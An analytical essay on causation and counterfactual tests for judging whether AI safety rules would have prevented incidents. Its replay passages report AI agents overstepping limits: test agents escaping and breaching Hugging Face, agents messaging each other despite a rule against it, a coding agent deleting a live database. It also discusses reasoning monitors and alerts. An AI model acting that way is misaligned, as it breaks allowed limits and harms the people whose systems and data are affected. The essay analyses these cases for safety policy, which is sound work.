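The test also covers contributions that are too small to do harm alone. Suppose five people each put a drop of poison in a cup, and three drops are enough to kill. Nobody's drop was necessary for the death, but each was a necessary part of some set of three. The fuel sellers' algorithms could be causes of high prices in the same way.

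Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, objected that the test counts a huge number of things as causes. If a switchman's lapse lets two trains collide, the collision also depended on nobody checking his work. Bill Gates could have checked it, so the fact that he didn't is a cause too. Likewise, the lack of any law that would have stopped an accident is a cause of it. Fumerton and Kress found this tolerable because lawyers have other ways to pick out the causes that matter, but it makes a lack of regulation very easy to establish as a cause.

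They also argued that the test handles pre-emption badly. A collapsed bridge might stop a boat from reaching port when a second bridge further upstream has also collapsed. Wright held that the upstream collapse was not a cause, because the boat never got that far. Yet a river blocked upstream, a boat below the blockage and no other route are together enough to guarantee that the boat does not arrive. To exclude the upstream collapse, Wright has to require that the set of conditions be *causally* sufficient, which makes his definition of causation close to circular.

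The NESS test can also give the wrong result when harm depends on chance. If someone plants a bomb that goes off only when a radioactive atom happens to decay, no set of earlier conditions guarantees the explosion. Planting the bomb therefore fails the test, although it plainly caused the damage. A language model that responds differently to the same prompt from one run to the next raises a similar problem in practice.

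### The Halpern–Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl approached the problem by describing an event as a set of variables, with equations that state how each depends on the others. They published one definition of an actual cause in 2001 and a revised one in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it again. In that version, something is a cause of a harm if it meets three conditions:

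1. Both it and the harm actually happened.
2. Changing it would have removed the harm, if some set of other variables (possibly none) had kept the values they actually had.
3. It contains nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of it meets the other two conditions.

Halpern's main example is a case of pre-emption. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks accurately at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's rock hits the bottle only if Suzy's does not.

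| | What happened | Suzy does not throw | Suzy does not throw, and Billy's rock still does not hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy's rock hits | Yes | No | No |
| Billy's rock hits | No | Yes | No (held fixed) |
| The bottle shatters | Yes | Yes | No |

The but-for test, in the middle column, does not count Suzy's throw as a cause. The last column holds one fact at its actual value, and the bottle then survives without her throw, so her throw was a cause. Billy's throw was not, because Suzy's rock breaks the bottle without it, whichever facts are held fixed. The collapse of the upstream bridge was not a cause either, because the first bridge stops the boat whether or not the upstream one is standing.

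The result is different when the harm is overdetermined. If lightning and an arsonist's match are each enough to burn a forest, neither alone meets the definition, but the two together do, and Halpern calls each "part of a cause". Inverting a fault tree gives the same pair, as the smallest group of events whose absence would have saved the forest.

Holding facts fixed can look arbitrary, since it means imagining that Suzy does not throw and Billy's accurate rock still misses. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025), which generalises the definition, concedes that the idea seems ad hoc at first. The answer also depends on which variables the analyst includes. If the model has an extra variable for whether the match started the fire without any lightning, the lightning becomes a full cause and the match no longer counts even as part of one, though the events are the same. Halpern's defence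 is that the choice of variables shows what the analyst cares about. But in a dispute over a law, each side could choose the variables that suit it.

In another of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. If the poisoning is held fixed, the victim would have died without the antidote, so the definition counts the antidote as a cause of survival, even though there would have been no poison without it. Similarly, if a company runs a riskier test only because a rule made it install a safeguard, the definition credits the safeguard with preventing harm from a test that the company would not have run without the rule. Halpern addresses this by adding judgments about what is normal.

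In *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, Beckers (2020) criticised the whole family of definitions for fitting intuitions about examples instead of starting from principles. He combined the NESS test with a requirement that a cause make some difference. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) reports that researchers are still producing new proposals and counterexamples. Halpern wrote that he knew no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one.

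### A missing rule can be a cause of a harm it would not have prevented

Both repairs identify what contributed to a harm. Whether a rule would have prevented the harm is a separate question, and the but-for test is the right test for it, because putting out one fire would not have saved a house that would have burned anyway.

A failure can count as a cause of harm even if correcting it alone would not have prevented the harm. Hart and Honoré imagined a fire that two people could have averted only if each had turned off a switch. Neither did, and Hart and Honoré counted both failures as causes.

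Suppose an AI company tests hacking agents with no alarm on its network and no instruction to stop a test when an alarm sounds. An agent gets out and steals data. A law requiring alarms would not have prevented the theft if the staff had let the test continue, as OpenAI's on-call staff did after the alert of 27 June. A law requiring staff to stop the test after an alarm would not have prevented it either, because no alarm would have sounded. The two laws together would have prevented it, and by Hart and Honoré's reasoning the absence of each was a cause of the theft.

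A supporter can therefore be right that the lack of an alarm law contributed to the theft, and a critic can be right that the law would not have prevented it. The critic is wrong to reject the alarm law as useless, then reject the stopping law for the same reason, and conclude that regulation could not have helped.

Even the claim about contribution can be disputed when both causes are failures to act. Hart and Honoré held that an employer's failure to supply a safeguard did not cause an injury if the worker would not have used it, which is hard to square with their view of the switches. Another example is a rental company that fails to repair a car's brakes and a driver who fails to press them. Wright blamed only the driver, because bad brakes matter only when someone presses them. Fischer reversed the argument, saying that failing to press the brakes matters only when they work. He concluded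 that the NESS test gives too many answers in such cases and that the choice has to rest on policy or intuition, which may be why courts have ruled both ways.

### What crime research has found about displacement

Criminologists have long asked whether blocked offenders go elsewhere. Much of their evidence comes from studies of situational crime prevention, which makes crime harder or riskier in particular settings, for example with better locks or identity checks. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations containing 574 observations. They found displacement in 26% of the observations and a spill-over benefit, meaning that crime also fell outside the measure's target, in 27%.

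Changing methods is the kind of displacement most like switching AI tools. *The Evidence on Displacement*, a guide for police from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, reports that the evaluations checked for a change of method only 49 times and found it 11 times (22%).

These figures count observations, not people, so they do not mean that about a quarter of blocked offenders carried on elsewhere. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains that reviewers recorded any evidence "consistent with" displacement. According to the guide, displacement may also go unnoticed if offenders move to another jurisdiction or to crimes that victims rarely report. In the thirteen studies that allowed a comparison of size, any displacement to other places was on average smaller than the reduction in crime.

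According to the guide, displacement depends on how motivated offenders are, what they already know how to do, and which other opportunities are nearby. A casual shoplifter is unlikely to travel to a distant supermarket after the local one improves its security, while a career criminal or someone with an addiction is more likely to keep offending. After new identity checks greatly reduced cheque fraud in Sweden, researchers found no sign that offenders had turned to a range of other crimes.

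Two of these factors suggest that AI misuse moves more easily than street crime. Another chatbot is a few clicks away, and someone who can write a prompt for one can write it for another. The Tumbler Ridge shooter did not have to switch companies. AI agents may be even less constrained, since hundreds of copies can try different routes at once without getting tired or discouraged.

### Whether a blocked AI user would have switched

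When an AI company refuses a request or bans an account, it does to one user what a rule might require it to do to many. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan a covert online campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report largely followed the original plan, and OpenAI found matching posts online.

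A law requiring the refusal would therefore not have prevented the campaign. It is less clear whether another AI model took ChatGPT's place. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) reported that the campaign likely used Chinese models running on local machines, and OpenAI's evidence shows that the wider operation used such models, including DeepSeek and Qwen. But the operation also had hundreds of staff, who may have carried out the campaign without AI, using a plan the user had drafted before the refusal. In that case, even a ban on every AI model might not have stopped the campaign.

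The refusal may still have weakened or slowed the campaign, but OpenAI had no version planned with ChatGPT's help to compare it with. The posts that OpenAI found attracted almost no attention, and the user reported that platforms had removed nearly 200 of the operation's accounts within days. If harm means the number of people misled, a rule about removing fake accounts might have mattered more than one about chatbots.

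A case from Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) is closer to pre-emption. According to TNW's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, banning the account did not affect a surveillance system that had used Claude, because the system was already running on local models too.

Neither case shows how often blocked users switch. Anthropic says it chose its cases for being notable and novel, not typical, and well-resourced state operations are the users one would most expect to carry on. A user who gave up after a refusal would probably not be chosen as a case. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* points out that Anthropic can see misuse only of its own models, so it would also lose track of anyone who moved to another company.

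Software developers usually stay with the same provider when it withdraws an AI model they use. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined projects in this position and found that only 8% of the 2,236 changes that named a replacement moved to a different provider. This is weak evidence about people who misuse AI, because the developers usually had an approved successor from the same company, whereas a banned user has to leave or evade the ban.

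To judge a particular incident, an investigator needs to know what the alternatives could do at the time. Testing the same request on models that were freely available then would help, but testing it on newer ones could make switching look easier than it was. The investigator also needs evidence of what the user did next, such as logs from other companies. A model running on the user's own computer leaves no such logs, so the evidence would have to come from a seized device or the user's documents.

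To measure displacement in general, companies would have to pool data on misuse before and after one of them tightened its controls. Researchers did something similar for a British neighbourhood renewal programme. They monitored 383 surrounding zones and found that crime had moved into 2% of them, while 23% saw spill-over benefits. For the campaign against Takaichi, the most useful evidence would be anything its planners wrote, and any prompts they gave to other models, in the roughly two weeks between the refusal and the status report.

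## Rerunning the incident with the rule in force

Volvo's simulations replayed the Tempe crash with one safeguard restored, and an analyst can test a rule the same way. A replay can also show what a fault tree leaves out, such as a collision at a lower speed or an AI agent that tries another route after a refusal. The method has four steps, and each rests on an assumption.

1. Rebuild the incident from records. This assumes that the records include everything that mattered.
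2. Change only what the rule would have changed. This assumes that the analyst knows how people would have complied, so a replay takes the second link for granted.
3. Run the rebuilt incident forward. This assumes that the people and machines in the replay react as the real ones would have.
4. Compare the result with a replay that leaves the rule out. This assumes that the replay without the rule reproduces the original harm.

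The incident also has to be rerun without the rule, even though the real outcome is known, because the reconstruction may not reproduce it. Suppose a shed is rebuilt to test whether a lock would have stopped a thief, but the new door is so stiff that he can't get in even when it is unlocked. If he also fails when it is locked, we can't tell whether the lock would have stopped him.

A rerun that changes only the rule also leaves out any adjustments people might have made in advance. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, tested this with AI agents that ran commands in an isolated environment while a second model scored each command's risk. When the researchers told the agents about the gate that acted on these scores, more runs ended in an abort than a replay of earlier logs had predicted. Companies have more time to adjust than an agent does, since legislatures usually pass laws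 months before they take effect.

### Waymo's simulations of fatal crashes

*Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) replayed crashes with the software from Waymo's driverless taxis in place of a human driver. It started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017 and simulated 72 of them. It left out the rest because documents were missing, or because the vehicles or roads were unlike those Waymo used.

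An outside engineering firm reconstructed each vehicle's path and speed without knowing who would use the results or why. The researchers then labelled each driver as either the initiator, who made the first unexpected move, such as turning across traffic, or the responder, who had to react to it. The software took over one role at a time, which gave 91 simulations.

| Driver that the software replaced | Simulations | No crash | Less severe crash | Same crash |
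|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 (82%) | 4 (10%) | 3 (8%) |

In all three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the car from behind.

The perfect score for initiators is less impressive than it looks, because many of those drivers had run a red light or drifted out of their lane, and software that obeys traffic lights and stays in its lane will rarely repeat those mistakes. It may make other mistakes, but a collection of human crashes cannot reveal them, as Scanlon and colleagues acknowledged.

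The researchers also had to decide where to place the simulated car. If the human driver had been speeding, a simulated car that kept to the limit would have arrived later and might have missed the other vehicle. The but-for test would then count the speed limit as preventing the crash, although driving even faster might have prevented it too. To remove this luck, the researchers timed the simulated car so that the two vehicles would still collide if neither reacted. Their results therefore show how the software would have handled the danger, not whether the danger would have arisen.

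The most obvious criticism is that Waymo tested its own software in its own simulator and had a commercial interest in the result. Safe Home Alabama's *Waymo Simulated Real-World Crashes to Prove Its Self-Driving Cars Can Prevent Deaths* noted that companies were using such safety claims to press regulators for permission to run more driverless cars. The blind reconstructions reduce this problem but do not remove it, because Waymo still chose the software, the simulator and the timing.

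Scanlon and colleagues listed other weaknesses. They used one reconstruction of each crash, often based only on police records, and mostly left out other traffic. They simulated average sensor performance, so the software was never tested with worse-than-average sensing. The other driver never braked or swerved, which probably made the test harder for Waymo.

The result also depends on which drivers the software is compared with. The study used the people who actually crashed, some of whom may have been drunk, tired or distracted. *Collision avoidance effectiveness*, a later study of the same crashes, added a model of an attentive human driver. A test of a rule requiring driver monitoring would need a similar comparison, because monitoring might achieve much of the same benefit without replacing the driver.

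The 2021 results are for software that Waymo has long since replaced. Simulation has also improved. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents CrashSim, which generates crashes in which the other driver notices the danger and responds. Like real drivers, its simulated drivers mostly brake as the collision approaches, while those in two competing systems mostly keep accelerating.

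Real crash rates, unlike the replays, include crashes the software causes, but severe crashes are too rare to count quickly. Waymo's cars had no severe crashes in 6.1 million miles on public roads in 2019, and Scanlon and colleagues thought human drivers would probably have had few over that distance too. They cited estimates that it would take over 10 billion miles to measure an effect on fatal crashes, so simulation is still useful for the rarest harms.

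### The Silicon Valley Bank review

A replay can also be a recalculation. Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023 when its depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Congress had exempted many banks of its size from stricter rules in 2018, and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had loosened its own rules in 2019. In an April 2023 review of the Fed's supervision, staff applied the older rules to the bank's reported figures.

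One of those rules was the liquidity coverage ratio, which divides the assets a bank can quickly turn into cash by the net withdrawals expected over 30 days of stress. The ratio must be at least 100%. The Fed calculated that the bank's ratio would have been about 91% in December 2022, leaving the bank $8 billion short. By February the ratio would have been 83%, a shortfall of $14 billion.

The answer depends on the version of the rule. The 2019 rules included a reduced ratio, which the bank would have met in every month from March 2022 to February 2023. That requirement would not have applied to the bank until late 2023.

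The older rule would have covered the bank because it had more than $10 billion in foreign exposure, though the Fed noted that the bank might have kept that figure lower to avoid the rule. The bank might also have held more liquid assets if the rule had applied. The shortfall therefore shows how much the bank would have had to change, not that it would have broken the rule. There is some evidence, though, that it would have been slow to comply. From the third quarter of 2022 it had to run its own liquidity stress tests, and it did not hold enough liquid assets to meet them.

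Critics replied that meeting the ratio would not have stopped the run. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*, depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, and the bank expected to lose over $100 billion more the next day. A shortfall of $14 billion at a ratio of 83% implies that the rule required about $80 billion in liquid assets. That would have covered the withdrawals on 9 March but not those expected on 10 March. *A Mea Culpa from the Fed*, published by the think tank American Action Forum, also disputed the review's wider explanation, putting more weight on inflation and the Fed's own interest rate rises than on the 2018 reform.

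Supporters of the old rules argue more convincingly that the run might never have started. The run followed the bank's announcement on 8 March that it had sold securities at a loss and wanted to raise capital. The old rules would have counted $1.9 billion of unrealised losses against the bank's capital, which might have led it to raise money earlier. However, its main capital ratio would have fallen only from 12.1% to 10.4%. The bank would also have had to publish its liquidity ratio every quarter, which the Fed estimated at 73% for September 2022. Publishing a figure like that might have forced the bank to fix the problem, or it might have started the run six months sooner.

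The recalculation cannot settle this, and the Fed wrote only that the older requirements "may have resulted" in more capital and liquidity. Other parts of the review were even harder to test. bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* described the most interesting conclusions as also "the most nebulous", starting with the claim that a change in supervisory attitudes had weakened oversight, which cannot be tested by recalculation.

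### Why one replay of an AI agent is not enough

Waymo's researchers simulated each crash five times, and whether the cars collided never varied between runs. AI agents are much less consistent. Given the same task, the same agent may delete a database on one run and ask for permission on the next. Investigators replaying an incident therefore have to measure how often the harm occurs with and without the safeguard. They can use those frequencies to help estimate the probability of necessity.

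Detecting a small difference takes many runs. Suppose an agent causes harm in 2% of runs without a safeguard and 1% with it. In 100 runs of each, the analyst would expect two harmful runs without the safeguard and one with it. But about 39% of the time, the agent with the safeguard would have at least as many harmful runs as the other by chance.

A standard formula gives the number of runs, *n*, that each condition needs:

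*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The two harm rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For 2% and 1%:

*n* = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0099) ÷ 0.0001 ≈ 2,300

The comparison therefore needs about 4,600 runs in total. A safeguard that halves a more common harm is much easier to test.

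| Harm without the safeguard | Harm with it | Runs needed in each condition |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 120 |
| 10% | 5% | 430 |
| 2% | 1% | 2,300 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 23,500 |

A replay in which no run causes harm is also weaker evidence than it appears. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, calculated that 15 harmless runs are compatible with a true harm rate of up to about 20%, and 30 runs with up to 11%. By the same method, it takes about 380 harmless runs to lower the limit to 1%.

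An analyst can save runs by starting just before the dangerous moment. Suppose one run in ten reaches that moment, and harm follows in 20% of those without the safeguard and 10% with it. The overall rates are still 2% and 1%, but an analyst who starts at that moment needs only about 200 runs per condition. This works only if the safeguard does not change how often the agent reaches that moment.

The restored runs must also behave like ordinary ones. Zhao and colleagues checked this for two versions of a gate that refused risky commands and let the agent try again. They restarted runs from the refused commands and predicted harm in 27.9% and 15.8% of runs. The rates in live tests were 28.8% and 16.5%.

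All these calculations assume the runs are independent. In the Hugging Face attack, about 1,200 agents shared one message board, so repeating the attack with 1,200 agents would count as one run, not 1,200.

### Replays with a safeguard added

Wang and colleagues rebuilt 96 reported incidents offline and, for nearly all of them, built a matching version without the reported cause. In one incident, from July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database. The software's tests used the live database in the rebuilt version and a temporary one in the matching version. Current models wiped the data in about half of the runs with the live database and in none of the 15 runs without it. Across all the incidents, the five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the reported cause and in at most 1% of runs without it.

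For about half of the rebuilt incidents, the researchers then added safeguards suggested by the report or the company's later fix. Harm fell to between 1% and 7% of runs, depending on the model. When a simulated user had to approve the agent's actions, none of 135 runs caused harm. With automatic checks, such as lists of allowed actions and spending limits, about 4% of runs caused harm. The researchers also wrote attacks adapted to such checks for a smaller set of incidents, and 28% of those runs caused harm.

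A law requiring human approval would look excellent on these numbers partly because the simulated user approved only actions that the task called for. Real people get tired and approve things without reading them, much as the operator at Tempe stopped watching the road. One model also finished a smaller share of its tasks with approval, 7 of 27 compared with 94 of 234 without any safeguard.

The choice of model can also make a test misleading. Few reports name the model involved, so the researchers mostly used current ones. They could reproduce 23 of the rebuilt incidents, including a $441,000 cryptocurrency transfer, only with older or weaker models. Someone who tested a rule on a newer model might wrongly conclude that the original agent didn't need it.

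The result also depends on what the agent does after a refusal. Zhao and colleagues measured a harm rate of 28.8% in live runs under one gate, where agents tried again after being refused. If they had assumed that each refusal ended the run, they would have estimated 24.5%, just below their 25% limit for approving the gate. The same assumption would make a rule that blocks an action look as effective as one that stops the agent.

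Other studies change a single step or add rules after a failure. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) returned failed office tasks to the point just before one action, replaced that action and let the agent continue five times. Because an agent may succeed on a second try anyway, they subtracted the success rate of five reruns that kept the original action. For five of 62 failures, none of the 13 models they tested found a single change that helped. One of the best models at finding fixes afterwards was the worst of five at intervening during the task. A rule that requires one model to supervise another should therefore be tested on live runs, without telling the supervisor how the run ended.

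*AIR* (2026) reports a much larger effect. On 100 coding tasks, incidents fell from 54 to 6 after the system wrote new safety rules in response to each failure, then to zero after another round. But each round used the same 100 tasks. A legislature has to write its rule before the incident, so the result is better evidence about preventing repeats than about preventing the original harm.

Wang and colleagues also replayed the start of the Hugging Face attack, using 70 copies of a small Anthropic model. Half of them needed a key held by another agent to finish their task. When a settings file listed a shared message board, 11 of those 35 posted requests for help. When it listed a read-only page instead, none of the 70 agents posted. In a separate run with a rule against messaging other agents, 39 of 50 agents without a key posted anyway. That run had more agents and slightly different instructions,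 so it does not isolate the effect of the rule. Still, it suggests that a law requiring companies to remove shared services from tests would do more than one requiring them to forbid their use. The replay went no further because the researchers could not rebuild the flaws that let the real agents escape.

OpenAI ran its own tests on the attack and described them in its technical report. In preliminary experiments, its models broke into systems outside the task at less than 1% of the earlier rate when given the instructions and software from its Codex coding product. OpenAI also concluded that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

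That is relevant to the monitoring duty that OpenAI asked California to adopt in August. But OpenAI expanded its monitoring after it knew what to look for. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and staff let the test continue after the alert on 27 June. OpenAI now expects them to pause an activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false. A replay of the monitoring rule would have to include the staff and compare what they do with and without that instruction.

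## Putting a probability on prevention

An analyst can combine the four links into one estimate by multiplying their probabilities, as long as each probability assumes that the earlier links held. Take a rule requiring AI companies to stop a test as soon as a security alert sounds. For an incident like the Hugging Face attack, an analyst might choose these invented figures:

P(prevention) = P(rule applies) × P(staff stop the test, if it applies) × P(stopping shuts the agents out, if staff stop it) × P(no other route, if the agents are shut out)

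= 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.30

Every link is more likely than not to hold, yet the rule would probably not have prevented the attack.

Each term is a conditional probability, and the condition affects the answer. A company whose staff obey such a rule may also isolate its tests well, so stopping a test may work more often there than at companies in general. If so, an analyst who uses the average for all companies will get too low a figure. Splitting a link into smaller steps can also make the figure too low. If the analyst divides the second link into writing an instruction, training staff and obeying it, and gives each step 0.8, the link falls from 0.6 to 0.51, though nothing about the company has changed.

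The product also covers only one way the rule could have helped. If the rule contained a second duty that also had a 30% chance of preventing the attack, and the two were independent, the chance that at least one would have worked would be about 51%. In practice the combined chance is lower, because both duties depend on whether the rule applied at all.

### Ranges, and which link to study first

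A single probability doesn't show how little the analyst may know. The table gives a range for each link and shows what the probability of prevention would be if further research made that link certain.

| Link | Estimate | Range | P(prevention) if the link were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule applies | 0.9 | 0.8 to 1.0 | 34% |
| Someone acts differently | 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 50% |
| The action breaks the sequence of causes | 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 43% |
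| The harm does not come by another route | 0.8 | 0.65 to 0.95 | 38% |

Multiplying the four lowest values gives 10%, and multiplying the four highest gives 68%. These extremes are unlikely if the errors in the four estimates are unrelated. If every value within each range is also equally likely, the product falls between about 17% and 46% nine times out of ten. But someone who is too optimistic about regulation may overestimate all four links, in which case the wider range is safer to report.

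The link to study first is usually the one with the largest ratio between its highest and lowest values, because the product changes by the same ratio. The second and third links both have ranges 0.4 wide, but going from the lowest to the highest value doubles the answer for the second link and multiplies it by 1.8 for the third. The second is also the only link that could raise the answer above one half by itself. How hard a link is to check matters too, and the first is usually the easiest.

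### Pearl's three steps

The product relies on someone's estimate for each link. Judea Pearl's method calculates a counterfactual from a structural causal model of how the incident came about, which is a set of variables and equations of the kind the Halpern–Pearl definition uses. As Pearl (2013) explains in *Structural counterfactuals*, the model also contains background conditions whose causes it leaves out. Given probabilities for these conditions, it yields a probability for any counterfactual about its variables.

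Suppose a coding agent deleted a company's database, and someone claims that a rule requiring human approval of deletions would have prevented it. In a simple model, the company loses the database if the agent tries to delete it, unless there is an approval step and an attentive reviewer. In this invented example, the background conditions depend on the time of day.

| | Busy hours | Quiet hours |
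|---|---|---|
| Share of runs | 50% | 50% |
| Agent tries to delete the database | 8% | 2% |
| Reviewer would be attentive | 65% | 95% |

1. **Update on what happened.** The company lost the database, so the agent must have tried to delete it. Attempts are four times as common in busy hours, so there is an 80% chance that this was a busy hour.
2. **Change one thing.** Add the approval step and leave everything else as it was.
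3. **Predict.** The reviewer would have stopped the deletion with probability 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.71.

An analyst who skipped the first step would use the reviewer's average attentiveness, 80%, and overestimate the chance that the rule would have prevented the deletion. If the logs showed that the deletion happened during a busy hour, that chance would fall to 65%.

Pearl uses two sentences to show how changing a fact differs from learning one. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", but few accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have". In the first, we know Kennedy was killed, so someone else must have done it if Oswald didn't. In the second, we imagine history without Oswald's shot, and Kennedy might not have died. Claims about what a rule would have prevented are of the second kind, and so is the claim that the harm would have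 happened some other way.

Many replays of AI agents skip the updating step. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) distinguishes a fresh prediction, which starts from the same history and tries a new action, from a true counterfactual, in which the other drivers also move as they actually did. Waymo's crash simulations were closer to true counterfactuals because they kept the other vehicle's reconstructed path. Rerunning an agent from the start of its task gives only a fresh prediction, so the harm rates in such reruns need a further step before they can be applied to the incident.

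### Necessity and sufficiency

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper that dates from 2000, defined two quantities for that step. Applied to a missing safeguard, they are:

- **Probability of necessity:** the chance that a harm which occurred without the safeguard would not have occurred with it.
- **Probability of sufficiency:** the chance that a case which ended safely with the safeguard would have ended in harm without it.

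The first helps to judge whether a rule would have prevented a past incident, and the second helps to predict what would happen if a legislature repealed it.

The probability that a factor was necessary for an outcome can be very different from the probability that it would be enough to produce it. Pearl's *Sufficient Causes* (2019) uses the example of a fire that needs both a struck match and oxygen. Striking a match in an ordinary room nearly always starts a fire, because the oxygen is already there, but supplying oxygen to a room without any rarely does, because people seldom strike matches. A missing safeguard is often like the oxygen, because the harm couldn't have happened without its absence but also needed something much rarer.

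Musio and Dawid (2023) give a medical example in *Individual Causation with Biased Data*. A 20-year-old man who took a particular COVID-19 vaccine had about a 3 in 10,000 chance of developing myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, within 28 days. If he did develop it, they put the probability that the vaccine caused it at 0.97 or more.

### Calculating the probability of necessity

The simplest formula requires that the cases with and without the safeguard be alike in every other way that affects harm. Statisticians then call the comparison unconfounded. Random assignment is the usual way to achieve this. Writing P(harm | safeguard) for the chance of harm when the safeguard is in place:

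probability of necessity ≥ 1 − P(harm | safeguard) ÷ P(harm | no safeguard)

If an agent causes 6 harms per 10,000 runs without a safeguard and 1.5 with it, the probability that the safeguard would have prevented a harm that occurred without it (the probability of necessity) is at least 1 − 1.5 ÷ 6 = 75%.

The formula gives a minimum because the safeguard might cause harms of its own. An approval step, for example, could delay an urgent shutdown. At the same rates, 20,000 runs would produce 12 harms without the safeguard and 3 with it. Both columns below fit those totals.

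| What would happen in each run | Safeguard never causes harm | Safeguard causes as much harm as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Harm with or without the safeguard | 3 | 0 |
| Harm only without it | 9 | 12 |
| Harm only with it | 0 | 3 |
| No harm either way | 19,988 | 19,985 |

The safeguard would have prevented 9 of the 12 harms (75%) in the first column and all 12 in the second. Nobody can observe the same run both with and without the safeguard, so the harm rates cannot show which column is right.

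The assumption behind the first column is often reasonable, but data can only refute it, not confirm it. It would be false if harm were more common with the safeguard than without it. Here harm is less common with the safeguard, but the safeguard may still cause a few harms while preventing many more. Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, therefore prefer to leave the assumption out and report a range.

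Under the assumption, the probability of sufficiency in this example is only about 0.045%, or one run in 2,200. Detecting the difference between 6 and 1.5 harms per 10,000 runs takes about 29,000 runs in each condition, by the formula used earlier for replays.

There is a maximum as well:

probability of necessity ≤ P(no harm | safeguard) ÷ P(harm | no safeguard)

The maximum probability that a safeguard would have prevented a harm is the chance of no harm with the safeguard divided by the chance of harm without it. For rare harms this is above 1, so it rules nothing out, but it becomes useful when harm is common. Suppose investigators restart an agent from the moment before it deleted the database, and it deletes the database in 90% of runs without a safeguard and 30% with one. The probability that the safeguard would have prevented the deletion is then at least 1 − 0.3 ÷ 0.9 = 67% and at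 most 0.7 ÷ 0.9 = 78%. Starting a replay close to the harm can therefore narrow the range a great deal, provided the safeguard would not have acted earlier.

### Why halving a risk does not mean preventing a harm

If a rule would have halved the risk of an incident, and the comparison is unconfounded, the probability that it would have prevented a particular incident (the probability of necessity) is between 50% and 100%. Evidence of a halved risk is often presented as evidence that the rule would have prevented the incident, but at the bottom of that range the claim is as likely to be false as true.

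Critics can make the opposite mistake by concluding that a rule that would have cut the risk by 30% would have had only a 30% chance of preventing this incident. The 30% is again a minimum. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* calls it a common fallacy to confuse the proportional reduction in harm with the probability of causation.

Pearl's coin example shows that a rule's average effect can differ greatly from the probability that it would have prevented a particular incident. A player who guesses the toss of a fair coin wins half the time with either guess, so a trial would show that the choice makes no difference on average. Yet a player who has just won by guessing heads can be certain that tails would have lost. Similarly, a rule that causes as many harms as it prevents would show no average effect, but it might still have prevented the incident in dispute.

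Counting harms can also miss a delay. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* describes a person who would die during a study either way, but earlier if exposed to a hazard. The death count is the same, so the hazard appears harmless. Similarly, if a safeguard would have delayed an agent's break-in from March to October, the year would still have had one break-in. Whether the delay counts as prevention depends on whether the harm is defined as "the March break-in" or "a break-in this year".

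### When careful companies choose the safeguard

Companies that adopt a safeguard voluntarily may also be more careful in other ways, which confounds a simple comparison. Suppose companies chose to add an approval step to 10,000 deployments of an agent, and those deployments produce 4 harms. Another 10,000 without the step produce 20. The simple formula gives a minimum probability of 1 − 4 ÷ 20 = 80% that the approval step would have prevented a given harm. That figure may be too high, because the companies' other precautions could account for some of the difference.

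A trial can separate the effect of the approval step from the effect of a company being careful. Suppose researchers require the step in a random sample of all deployments and find 8 harms per 10,000, which would mean 16 across all 20,000. The careful companies already account for 4 of those, so the other companies would have had 12 harms with the step instead of 20. If the step never causes harm, it would have prevented 8 of the 20, or 40%.

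Tian and Pearl derived the general limits for data like these. The minimum is:

[P(harm) − P(harm if everyone had the safeguard)] ÷ P(no safeguard and harm)

In the example this is (24 − 16) ÷ 20 = 40%, counting harms among the 20,000 deployments. The maximum is:

[P(no harm if everyone had the safeguard) − P(safeguard and no harm)] ÷ P(no safeguard and harm)

Here the maximum formula gives a number far above 1, so the range is 40% to 100%. If the minimum formula gives a negative number, the minimum is zero. Tian and Pearl proved that nobody can narrow these limits without more data or stronger assumptions.

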